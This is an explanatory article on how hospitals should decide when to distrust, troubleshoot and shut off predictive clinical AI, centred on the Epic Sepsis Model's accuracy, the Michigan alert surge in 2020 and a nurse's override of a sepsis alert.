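# Hospital policies for predictive clinical AI: when to distrust a tool, how to troubleshoot it and how to shut it off

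## What a hospital policy for predictive AI has to cover

Predictive clinical AI is software that learns patterns from past patient records and gives a score, a category or an alert about a current hospital patient. The best-known tools estimate the risk of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Others estimate the risk of a fall, sudden deterioration or readmission after discharge. These tools affect patients only through the nurses and doctors who respond to their output or wait for an alert that never comes. A hospital that uses one therefore needs written rules for when staff should distrust it, how they find the cause of a wrong or missing score, who may shut it off and what replaces it.

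Most US hospitals use predictive AI. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reported in 2025 that 71 percent of acute care hospitals had predictive AI inside their electronic record in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) has the newest figures, from a survey that 2,203 hospitals answered in 2025. In that survey, 69 percent used predictive AI of some kind, and 57 percent had it integrated with the record. The 71 and 57 percent figures don't show a decline, because the earlier one leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know" and the later one counts them as non-users. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals.

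### From the record to the bedside

The Epic Sepsis Model is a typical example of how hospitals get predictive AI. It comes from Epic Systems, the market leader in US record software. By the company's count, 731 hospitals were running version 2 in August 2025. The model uses data that staff have already charted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists its inputs, including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures.

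A predictive tool can fail before it calculates anything, for example when a nurse charts a blood pressure an hour late, a laboratory feed drops out, or a test has not come back. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from version 2 of its sepsis model in the first hour of care unless a complete blood count, a routine blood test, is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed that advice when they tested version 2 at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). At one system, they had to exclude 30 percent of the sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a usable score.

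In the calculation step, version 2 turns 66 variables into a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The score only ranks patients, so a 40 does not mean a 40 percent chance of sepsis. A model of this type will usually return a number even when the data look nothing like the records used to train it. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) built one that marks unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead, but a hospital can't assume that its own tool has this safeguard.

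The tool notifies staff when a patient's score reaches the alert threshold, which each health system chooses. Epic suggested 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. The threshold has to be low enough to flag septic patients but high enough not to overwhelm staff with alerts.

The next step varies by hospital. Staff at Duke University Hospital follow hourly scores in a separate web application, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in New Orleans, used an Epic sepsis algorithm older than version 2 in 2022. Ochsner sorted patients into four risk bands and interrupted staff only for the top two. The nurse's alert highlighted abnormal vital signs and laboratory values. The nurse then answered whether the symptoms suggested an infection, whether at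 least two of the listed signs were present, and whether there was organ dysfunction that no chronic condition explained. If all three answers were yes, the nurse could order a lactate test, check vital signs more often and start a timer visible to the whole care team. Doctors got a separate alert when they entered orders or notes, which led to a panel of sepsis orders.

The weak points in this last stage are the answers people give and the rules for displaying alerts. A single "no" from the nurse silenced further alerts for 24 hours, and sepsis can develop well within that time.

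Most of these faults look the same at the bedside, where the nurse sees no alert. The patient's risk may really be low, or the blood count may be missing, the laboratory feed may be down, the threshold may be too high for this hospital's patients, or a colleague's answer this morning may have silenced the alert until tomorrow. The nurse often can't tell which from the screen, so the policy should give her someone to call and state plainly that a missing alert is no evidence that the patient is well.

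### What a working tool gets wrong

Staff can only recognise a broken tool if they know how often a working one errs. The two most important measures are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool alerts, and positive predictive value, the share of alerts that concern patients who have or develop the condition.

Wong and colleagues held sensitivity at 60 percent at every site so that they could compare the other performance measures. Scaled to 1,000 hospital encounters, their figures for Oregon Health & Science University give about 64 patients who develop sepsis, of whom the tool flags 38 and misses 26. It also flags about 112 of the 936 patients without sepsis. So even when the tool is working as expected, only 38 of the 150 patients it flags have sepsis, a positive predictive value of roughly a quarter.

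These numbers do not transfer well between hospitals. At Emory Healthcare the tool wrongly flagged 6 percent of patients without sepsis, compared with Oregon's 12 percent, but its positive predictive value was almost the same (25 percent against 26) because sepsis was rarer at Emory. The threshold that gave 60 percent sensitivity was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. If the first system had used a threshold of 37, it would have missed more cases even with no fault in the software.

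The unit of counting matters just as much. A policy that sets a minimum positive predictive value has to say whether it counts hospital stays or individual alerts, and over what period. If each hospital stay counts once, between 13 and 26 percent of the flagged patients at the four systems had sepsis. If every score above the threshold counts, and is correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, the figure falls to between 3 and 5 percent, or one case for every 21 to 35 alerts.

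A tool can become less accurate after launch because of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data its model was built on and the data it now receives. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of models trained on older diagnosis codes, which lost accuracy from 2020 onwards because the coronavirus pandemic brought in new codes. Changes in treatment, in the mix of patients or in the record system can also reduce accuracy. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that some drops come from technical errors that staff can correct, such as those that follow a revision of data standards. Sepsis tools may need the closest monitoring, since *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found that shift over time hurt sepsis prediction more than the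 other tasks it compared. In 2024, 79 percent of hospitals with predictive AI told ASTP/ONC that they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and another 18 percent said they did not know.

The people using a tool can also make mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. For example, a doctor might examine a feverish, confused patient but hold off on treatment because no alert has fired. An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) draws a parallel with the autopilots of the 1970s and 1980s, which turned pilots into supervisors and at first led to missed warnings, over-trust and a loss of manual skill. The loss of skill matters when a hospital shuts a tool off, because staff then have to do its work by hand.

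### The parties, and the word "provider"

The bedside clinician sees both the tool's output and the patient, and is usually the first person who could notice that the output doesn't fit the patient. The tool owner is the named person who answers for the tool inside the hospital. A governance committee approves tools and reviews how they perform. The IT person on call can check whether data are flowing and can disable a tool at night. The parties outside the hospital are the record-system vendor, the developer who built or supplied the tool, and the regulator. US rules have also required certified record systems to make available to the hospital certain facts about a tool, called source attributes.

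One organisation can hold several of these roles. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals with predictive AI, 74 percent had models from their record vendor, 68 percent from third parties and 55 percent from their own staff. A hospital can also help develop a model it buys. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues tuned version 2 on their own past patients before launch. If a tuned model fails, the vendor and the hospital each have some reason to suspect the other's work, so they should agree beforehand who investigates.

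"Provider" is also ambiguous. In US texts it mostly means the hospital or another care organisation, as it does in *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis*, the American Hospital Association's summary of advice from the safety organisation ECRI. Fixler and colleagues use it for the individual clinician. In the EU AI Act, the provider is the developer and the hospital is the "deployer". Copying "the provider shall monitor performance" from a European document into an American policy therefore moves the duty from the developer to the hospital. It is safer to write "hospital", "clinician" and "developer" throughout.

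### Three decisions that need separate rules

"Should we trust the AI?" runs together three decisions that differ in scope and in urgency. AHRQ tells hospital leaders to define roles for selecting, reviewing and monitoring tools and to train clinicians in when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. It leaves open who decides what. A sensible division follows from what each person can know and how fast each can act:

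| Decision | Scope | Evidence it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard one output | One patient, now | Findings about this patient that speak against the output | The treating clinician, who records the reason |
| Distrust the tool | All patients, or one group or unit, until someone has checked | A pattern across patients, or a known fault or change in the data | The tool owner, who reports to the governance committee |
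| Shut the tool off | The tool, or part of what it does, until restart | Grounds to think that running it is riskier than working without it | One named person, reachable at any hour; IT on call carries it out |

Clinicians don't need proof that a tool is faulty to disregard its output. Once they record that decision, it becomes an override. When three in four alerts are for patients without sepsis, clinicians will routinely disagree with them. The policy should set how long an override lasts. Ochsner's doctors could dismiss an alert because they did not believe the patient had sepsis, and this suppressed the alert for 24 hours, even though they had judged only the patient's condition at that moment.

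A single override is not enough reason to distrust the whole tool. One false alarm or miss isn't a sign of a fault, since a tool with 60 percent sensitivity misses four in ten cases even when it is working normally. A large number of overrides can also mislead, so hospitals need the recorded reasons as well as the count. In six months of 2022, Ochsner's nurses answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients but started the treatment protocol for only 39. Of the other 198, 182 were already receiving appropriate care. For them the alert was late or redundant, which calls for a different repair than an alert that is wrong.

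The opposite mistake is to wait for statistics when the cause is already clear. If the laboratory feed has been down since midnight, the tool owner knows enough to warn every unit immediately. Hospitals will often learn of such faults from ward staff, and both AHRQ and ECRI want hospitals to investigate staff concerns and provide a way to raise them.

Whether to shut a tool off depends on how it compares with what staff would do without it. A mediocre tool may still be better than no screening, and a hospital may have to shut off even a perfectly accurate one during an outage. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the Epic model in silent mode, where the tool computes scores that staff do not see, but they could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. When the alerts themselves cause harm, silent mode is often the better first step, since it stops them and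 keeps the scores for whoever has to find the fault.

The authority to shut off a tool should also rest with people who can act quickly. In the ASTP/ONC survey, 74 percent of hospitals with predictive AI held several bodies accountable for evaluating it. A special committee was the most common (66 percent) and IT staff the least (41 percent). These figures cover evaluation, not shut-off. Shared responsibility may work well for evaluation, but it works badly when a tool has to be shut off at three in the morning, because a committee cannot meet then and each body can assume that another will act.

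A planned retirement can wait for the committee. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, distinguishes retirement from removal for errors or poor performance. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) reserves "retirement" for tools that have served their purpose, such as a forecast of crowded emergency department days that became unnecessary once the hospital raised its daily staffing. When a tool is removed for errors or poor performance, someone also has to search for the patients it may have harmed while it was running.

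## Michigan Medicine's sepsis alerts: when a hospital should distrust a tool

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from its sepsis tool, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, because nurses reported too many of them. Karandeep Singh, who headed the university's committee for clinical AI, said nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*).

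Accounts of the pause differ. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, says that the committee decommissioned the model because its alerts were spurious. If so, the decision didn't last. Wong and colleagues mention in their study of version 2 that version 1 was triggering alerts at Michigan again before version 2 replaced it in late 2024. A hospital policy should use different words for a temporary stop and a permanent one, so that staff know which has happened.

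### How accurate the tool was before the pandemic

The pandemic did not ruin a good tool. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the tool's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6 out of 100, the threshold Michigan used on its wards. Their published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

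| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent), although it alerted for 18 percent of all hospitalisations. Of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of about 12 percent, so staff had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. That figure overstates the benefit, because clinicians had often acted already. Only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

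The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Michigan's result was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Most of this gap comes from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to the federal one and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Version 1 also took antibiotic orders as an input, so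 a doctor who suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering them. In a later evaluation cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Kamran and colleagues found that version 1's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than chance, when they used only predictions made before treatment began.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives, Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also make the tool miss more sepsis cases, and it already missed two in three at a threshold of 6.

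Michigan's mix of patients may also have made sepsis harder for this tool to predict. Version 1 performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Each hospital therefore has reason to test a tool on its own patients. The Michigan data ended in October 2019, six months before the pause, but the results weren't published until June 2021. A hospital can check its own stored scores without waiting for a published study.

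### Why the alerts rose in 2020

Wong and colleagues then counted version 1's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week, by days since first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
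|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. That share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied among smaller ones.

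Finlayson and colleagues attribute Michigan's problem to dataset shift, in which COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model had learned. That is plausible, but the alert counts can't confirm it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. If all the missing patients had been like this, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a share of 14 percent with no change in the model's accuracy. The drop in patients doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day. Those may have been false, or correct alerts about very sick people, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. To find out, the researchers would have had to check which flagged patients had sepsis, but they did not evaluate accuracy.

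The pause was still defensible. Nurses can answer only so many alerts in a shift, even if all of them are accurate, and Michigan's sepsis procedures assumed a bacterial infection. The hospital could tell within days that its staff were overwhelmed, but finding out why took longer, and the published data on the cause are still inconclusive.

### Causes and signs of dataset shift

Finlayson and colleagues give hospitals a checklist of changes that can make a model less accurate, grouped into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The table below condenses the checklist and includes some details from Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*.

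| What changes | Example | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | | |
| Scanners, devices or laboratory tests | A hip fracture model relied on which scanner took the image | A department replaces equipment or a test |
| Codes and terms in the record | Hospitals moved from one edition of the diagnosis codes to the next | IT announces new codes or note templates |
| Record software | A model of deaths in intensive care lost accuracy after a change of data software | Inputs or scores move after an update |
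| **Population and setting** | | |
| Patient groups | A city hospital acquires rural practices | Staff see patients unlike their usual ones |
| Place of use | An arthritis model's AUC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one | Scores make less sense in the new setting |
| Treatments | Statins threw off predictions of heart disease | Scores become consistently too high or too low |
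| Frequency of a disease | A chest X-ray model failed at hospitals with different pneumonia rates | Scores are off for one group of patients |
| Season | A model relies too much or too little on winter influenza | Errors return at the same time of year |
| Unexpected events | Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu pandemic | Staff report odd output after the event |
| **Behaviour** | | |
| Payment rules | Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold after new billing codes | Coding staff announce a change |
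| Patients' choices | A celebrity's diagnosis brings in people with few symptoms | Clinics notice a different mix of visitors |
| Clinical practice | A new order set changes when staff order tests | A department changes its routine |
| Disease definitions | Hospitals adopt different criteria for sepsis | A professional society revises its criteria |
| Reliance on the tool | Radiologists using mammography software detected less themselves | Monitoring shows staff following the tool too much or too little |

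The entry on clinical practice is especially relevant to sepsis tools, because models learn from a hospital's habits as well as its patients' physiology. The supplement cites a study in which, for up to 86 percent of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more useful to a model than the result. Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test only when they were worried, and a model learned to treat the order as a sign of risk. If a new order set makes the test routine, the model can raise everyone's score.

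The laboratory manager, the IT department or the coding office hears about most of these changes before ward staff do. If a policy relies on nurses to notice every problem, the hospital will miss changes that other departments planned months ahead. The checklist is expert advice, published without a test of whether hospitals that use it catch faults sooner. It takes little work to follow, though, and hospitals can add each line as a question to an existing change request form.

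### Version 2 and what has improved

The results for version 1 no longer apply to hospitals that have replaced it. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2.

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees, defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and let hospitals tune the model on their own records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems in 2023 to 2025. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With both at 60 percent sensitivity, version 2 had a positive predictive value of 13 to 26 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent for version 1. Version 2 performed better at every site. Michigan had the lowest AUC of the four.

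Other evaluations agree that version 2 ranks patients better and still produces many false alarms. Currey and Tarabichi tested it in one emergency department in 2025 and found an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for version 1. Two later studies ran it in silent mode:

| Evaluation | Tuned to the hospital? | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | No | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
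| Version 2, four systems, 2023–25 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by researchers) | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Version 2, Tufts Medicine, 2024 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applies three definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. It counts 5,832 sepsis cases by Sepsis-3, 3,881 by the criteria for national surveillance and 2,366 by those for federal quality reporting. A hospital that changes its definition can more than halve its sepsis count, and the measured accuracy of its tool will change too.

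Accuracy also varied by department. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where patients are harder to rank because nearly all of them are at high risk. The researchers detected no decline in accuracy over the nearly six-month study.

The Tufts result also depends on the unit of counting. Counting each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant score, gave the AUC of 0.86. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of only 0.62 when the predictions are judged hour by hour, with 4 percent of alerts correct. Silencing the tool for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUC to 0.53, because patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alert, and the silence then covered the hours when an alert would have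 been useful. This is a preprint on an untuned model at one health system, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But a hospital should test its silencing rule along with the model, because staff experience the two together.

### Criteria for distrusting a tool

The Michigan case and the later evaluations show what to measure, but no study has established when a hospital should stop trusting a tool. The sepsis-tool triggers below are proposals, and each hospital should adjust them to its own past data.

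| Criterion | What to measure | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | Alerts per 100 patients per day, averaged weekly | Rate above or below limits from the hospital's own baseline, or more alerts than staff can answer |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged stays with sepsis, by one named definition | Result below the lower limit from local testing |
| Missed cases | Share of sepsis cases with no alert before treatment began | Result above the upper limit from local testing |
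| Subgroup gaps | Missed cases and false alerts by age, sex, race and ward | A gap that local testing did not find, or that has widened |
| Changed inputs | Planned changes to tests, devices, codes, software or order sets | Any change to data the model uses, before it takes effect |
| Staff reports | Reports that output is wrong, excessive or absent | The same complaint from two units in a week, or one report of possible harm |

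Any one trigger should be enough for the tool owner to start a review and warn staff. The owner should tell them what looks wrong and what to do meanwhile, for example "sepsis alerts have doubled since Monday; assess patients as usual and do not rule out sepsis because there was no alert".

Some of these measures need large samples. If a hospital expects 25 percent of flagged patients to have sepsis and reviews 100 flagged stays each month, chance alone can move the monthly result between about 12 and 38 percent, using the usual limits of three standard deviations. Only a halving of the positive predictive value would stand out. With 400 stays, the lower limit rises to about 18.5 percent. A policy that requires action whenever the monthly figure falls below 24 percent would make staff respond to chance variation.

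Missed cases are harder to count because nobody gets an alert about them. At Michigan, about 5 percent of the unflagged stays involved sepsis, so a reviewer who opened 100 of those charts at random would find about five cases. It is more efficient to search all records by computer for cases that meet a fixed definition of sepsis and then check which of those patients had no alert. The monthly numbers are still small, so a hospital with 40 sepsis cases a month and an expected sensitivity of 60 percent would see a clear signal only if sensitivity fell below 37 percent. Pooling three months of cases raises that threshold to about 47 percent.

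A tool can have a good AUC for a subgroup and still miss most of its cases. In the Tufts study, the AUC for patients under 34 was 0.87, slightly better than the average for all ages. Yet at the chosen threshold the tool flagged only 35 percent of their sepsis cases, compared with 67 percent in patients over 69. It generally scored young patients with sepsis higher than those without it, but most of their scores were still too low to trigger an alert. It also wrongly flagged about a third of older patients without sepsis. The youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, so its estimate is rough. The study found no gap this large by race. A policy should therefore require subgroup figures for missed cases and false alerts at the threshold the hospital uses.

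Staff reports are worth collecting alongside the statistics because nurses' complaints led to the pause at Michigan. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to tell the person who reported a concern the outcome. People stop reporting if they hear nothing back. The form can be short, with fields for the time, the ward, what the tool showed and what seemed wrong.

Hospitals can't count on developers to supply all this. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a review found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. The policy should also set a date for retesting each tool even if no trigger has fired, because every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction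 model*.

### Setting a limit for the alert rate

The alert rate is the quickest of these measures to collect, because the hospital doesn't need to know which patients had sepsis. But whether the hospital notices a change can depend on the period over which it counts alerts.

A hypothetical hospital has 40 alerts on a normal day, close to the average for the 24 hospitals before the pandemic. If alerts occur independently, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (σ, or sigma) is the square root of its mean. A common rule is to investigate when a count exceeds the mean by three sigma. The daily limit is therefore 40 + 3 × √40, or about 59 alerts, and the weekly limit is 280 + 3 × √280, or about 330.

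| Period | Normal count | Sigma | Upper limit | Count after a 43% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 | 6.3 | 59 | 57 |
| Week | 280 | 16.7 | 330 | 400 |

After a 43 percent rise, a typical day brings 57 alerts, which is under the daily limit of 59, but the weekly total of 400 is far over the weekly limit. A lasting change stands out more in weekly counts because a week contains seven times as many alerts as a day, while its sigma is only √7, or about 2.6, times as large. Daily counts would scatter around 57, and more than a third of days would exceed 59. Someone looking at the daily chart would see the count cross the limit and come back, and could easily dismiss it.

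The hospital can catch a rise before the end of the week by adding up the last seven days' alerts every morning. Three days at 57 alerts and four at 40 make 331, just over the limit. The hospital should also set a lower limit, here about 230 a week, because a sudden drop in alerts can mean that data have stopped reaching the tool.

This calculation assumes that alerts are independent, but one patient who stays for ten days may trigger ten alerts, an outbreak affects several people on the same ward, and influenza raises the numbers everywhere. Real counts therefore vary more than the formula predicts. In the 24-hospital data, the average daily count had a week-to-week standard deviation of 42 in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, while independent alerts would have given about 11 or 12. Pooling many hospitals makes shared swings more prominent, so a single hospital may see a smaller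 gap between actual and predicted variation. If the true weekly sigma in the example were twice the formula's value, the limit would be 380 and 400 would still exceed it. If it were three times that value, the limit would be about 430 and the rise would go unnoticed.

The hospital can fix this by calculating sigma from its own past weeks, preferably at least half a year of them, and using the formula only until it has those data.

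A count also misleads when the number of patients changes. Suppose the invented hospital normally has 400 patients and 40 alerts a day, or 10 alerts for every 100 patients. It cancels surgery and drops to 260 patients, but still has 40 alerts a day. The weekly total is still 280, so a limit on the count would not detect that the rate has risen to about 15 per 100. At the old rate, 260 patients would produce about 182 alerts a week, with an upper limit of 222, well below the actual 280.

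Limits based on those eight earlier weeks come to 1,047 alerts a day for the count and 10.3 percent for the share of patients with an alert. In 2020, the share crossed its limit in the week that began 7 days after the first case, when the count was slightly below normal. The count crossed its limit only in the week that began on day 21, about when Michigan paused the alerts for its nurses. These figures are pooled and the limits were calculated in hindsight, so Michigan's own chart might have looked different. Still, a weekly rate could have prompted questions about two weeks earlier than a weekly count. The first answer might well have been "we cancelled surgery", which is harmless in itself, but the tool owner would have learned from it that the model now had a different set of patients.

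The alert count is still worth keeping next to the rate because it measures nurses' workload. They have to answer 57 alerts whether the hospital has 260 patients or 400.

### Outcomes that come late or change with treatment

Accuracy is harder to monitor than the alert rate, partly because it takes time to confirm which patients had sepsis. The surveillance definition of sepsis requires sustained antibiotic treatment, so nobody can apply it on the day of the alert, and billing codes arrive even later. A monthly report on positive predictive value therefore shows how the tool performed some weeks earlier. For early warning, a policy needs the alert rate and the list of changed inputs.

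Treatment creates a deeper problem, because preventing sepsis makes a tool look less accurate than it is. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 25 would develop sepsis if nobody acted, and misses another 17 who develop it. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 10 cases. The record now shows sepsis in 15 of the 100 flagged patients. The model is as good as before, but its positive predictive value appears to fall from 25 to 15 percent, and its sensitivity from 60 percent (25 of 42) to 47 percent (15 of 32).

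Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), using a model whose real accuracy never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40 percent below its true value and the observed positive predictive value about 65 percent below. A hospital that trusted those figures might abandon a tool that was helping.

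Sepsis tools can also look better than they are. Under Sepsis-3, a case counts only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, so some patients may meet the definition because of the alert. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated aren't counted as cases, so they don't appear as misses. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk for version 2, though the rate of recorded sepsis at their four health systems changed little after launch.

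A tool can be unsafe even when its accuracy is stable. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, but they no longer receive it and die sooner. The model predicted these earlier deaths, so its accuracy looks excellent. The paper's proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Sepsis care is more complicated, but the example is enough to rule out a policy of keeping or removing a tool based on its accuracy alone.

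Hospitals have several ways to correct for treatment, but each has drawbacks. A hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy in that group, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the tool. It could track deaths or time to antibiotics instead, but those also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases treatment prevented and adding them back. Their method worked in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. So far it also handles only one prediction per patient, while the Epic model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

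Until a better method exists, reviewers can read a sample of charts from flagged patients who never developed sepsis and record whether staff treated the patient after the alert and whether an infection was likely. If a patient received antibiotics promptly and had a positive blood culture, the case is weak evidence against the tool, even though the monthly report counts it as a false alarm.

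## A nurse against a sepsis alert: when a clinician should distrust one output

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused to start the intravenous fluids that a sepsis alert had prompted. His story, which he dates to "a few years ago", appeared in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* in 2026.

Hart was helping out in the emergency department. He was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's record system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were failing and that a routine volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead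 because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on a specific case, but told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". The article doesn't include the charge nurse's version, the tool's name or whether the woman had sepsis, so readers can't tell whether the fluids would have harmed her.

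The patient may well have had sepsis, since bacteria can enter the blood through a dialysis catheter. But the alert could at most indicate that she might have it. The protocol called for the fluids, so Hart could have been right to object to them even if the alert was correct. Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with fluids, drugs that tighten the blood vessels (vasopressors), or both, and *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) notes that kidney injury and heart failure can limit the use of either.

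### What would have made the objection count

The hospital said that clinical judgment comes first. By Hart's account, it prevailed in his case only because a doctor happened to overhear his objection. A written policy could have given that objection the same weight even if no doctor had been nearby.

The policy would have to separate the alert from the treatment. An alert should mean "assess this patient for sepsis now", and the protocol should list the findings that stop any automatic order. The list below is a proposal that a hospital's own sepsis doctors and nurses would need to correct and approve.

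| What the clinician finds | What it puts in doubt | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis, known kidney or heart failure, or signs of fluid in the lungs | The treatment attached to the alert | Hold the fluids, call the doctor and keep treating the patient as urgent |
| Another likely cause of the abnormal signs, such as bleeding | The prediction | Have a doctor examine the patient and record the likelier cause |
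| The team is already treating the infection | The need for the alert | Record the treatment and close the alert |
| Wrong patient, or old or missing data | The score itself | Assess the patient without the score and report the fault |
| The patient looks septic but there is no alert | The lack of an alert | Act as if the alert had fired |

The policy should let a nurse hold a treatment that a tool has triggered, provided she calls the responsible doctor at once. The doctor should come to the bedside within a time limit the hospital sets, and if nobody answers, the nurse should call the rapid response team. Hart's patient needed urgent treatment, so someone would still have had to manage her blood pressure during a hold on fluids. Only a doctor who has examined the patient should be able to reverse the hold. This rule would also have spared the charge nurse from choosing between a colleague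 and the protocol.

The record can give the finding, the action and the person who decided in one line: "Sepsis alert 14:10. Dialysis catheter, fluids held. Doctor called 14:12, at bedside 14:15, dopamine ordered." If the nurse thinks the tool itself is at fault, she should file a separate report, because a note in one patient's chart won't reach the tool owner.

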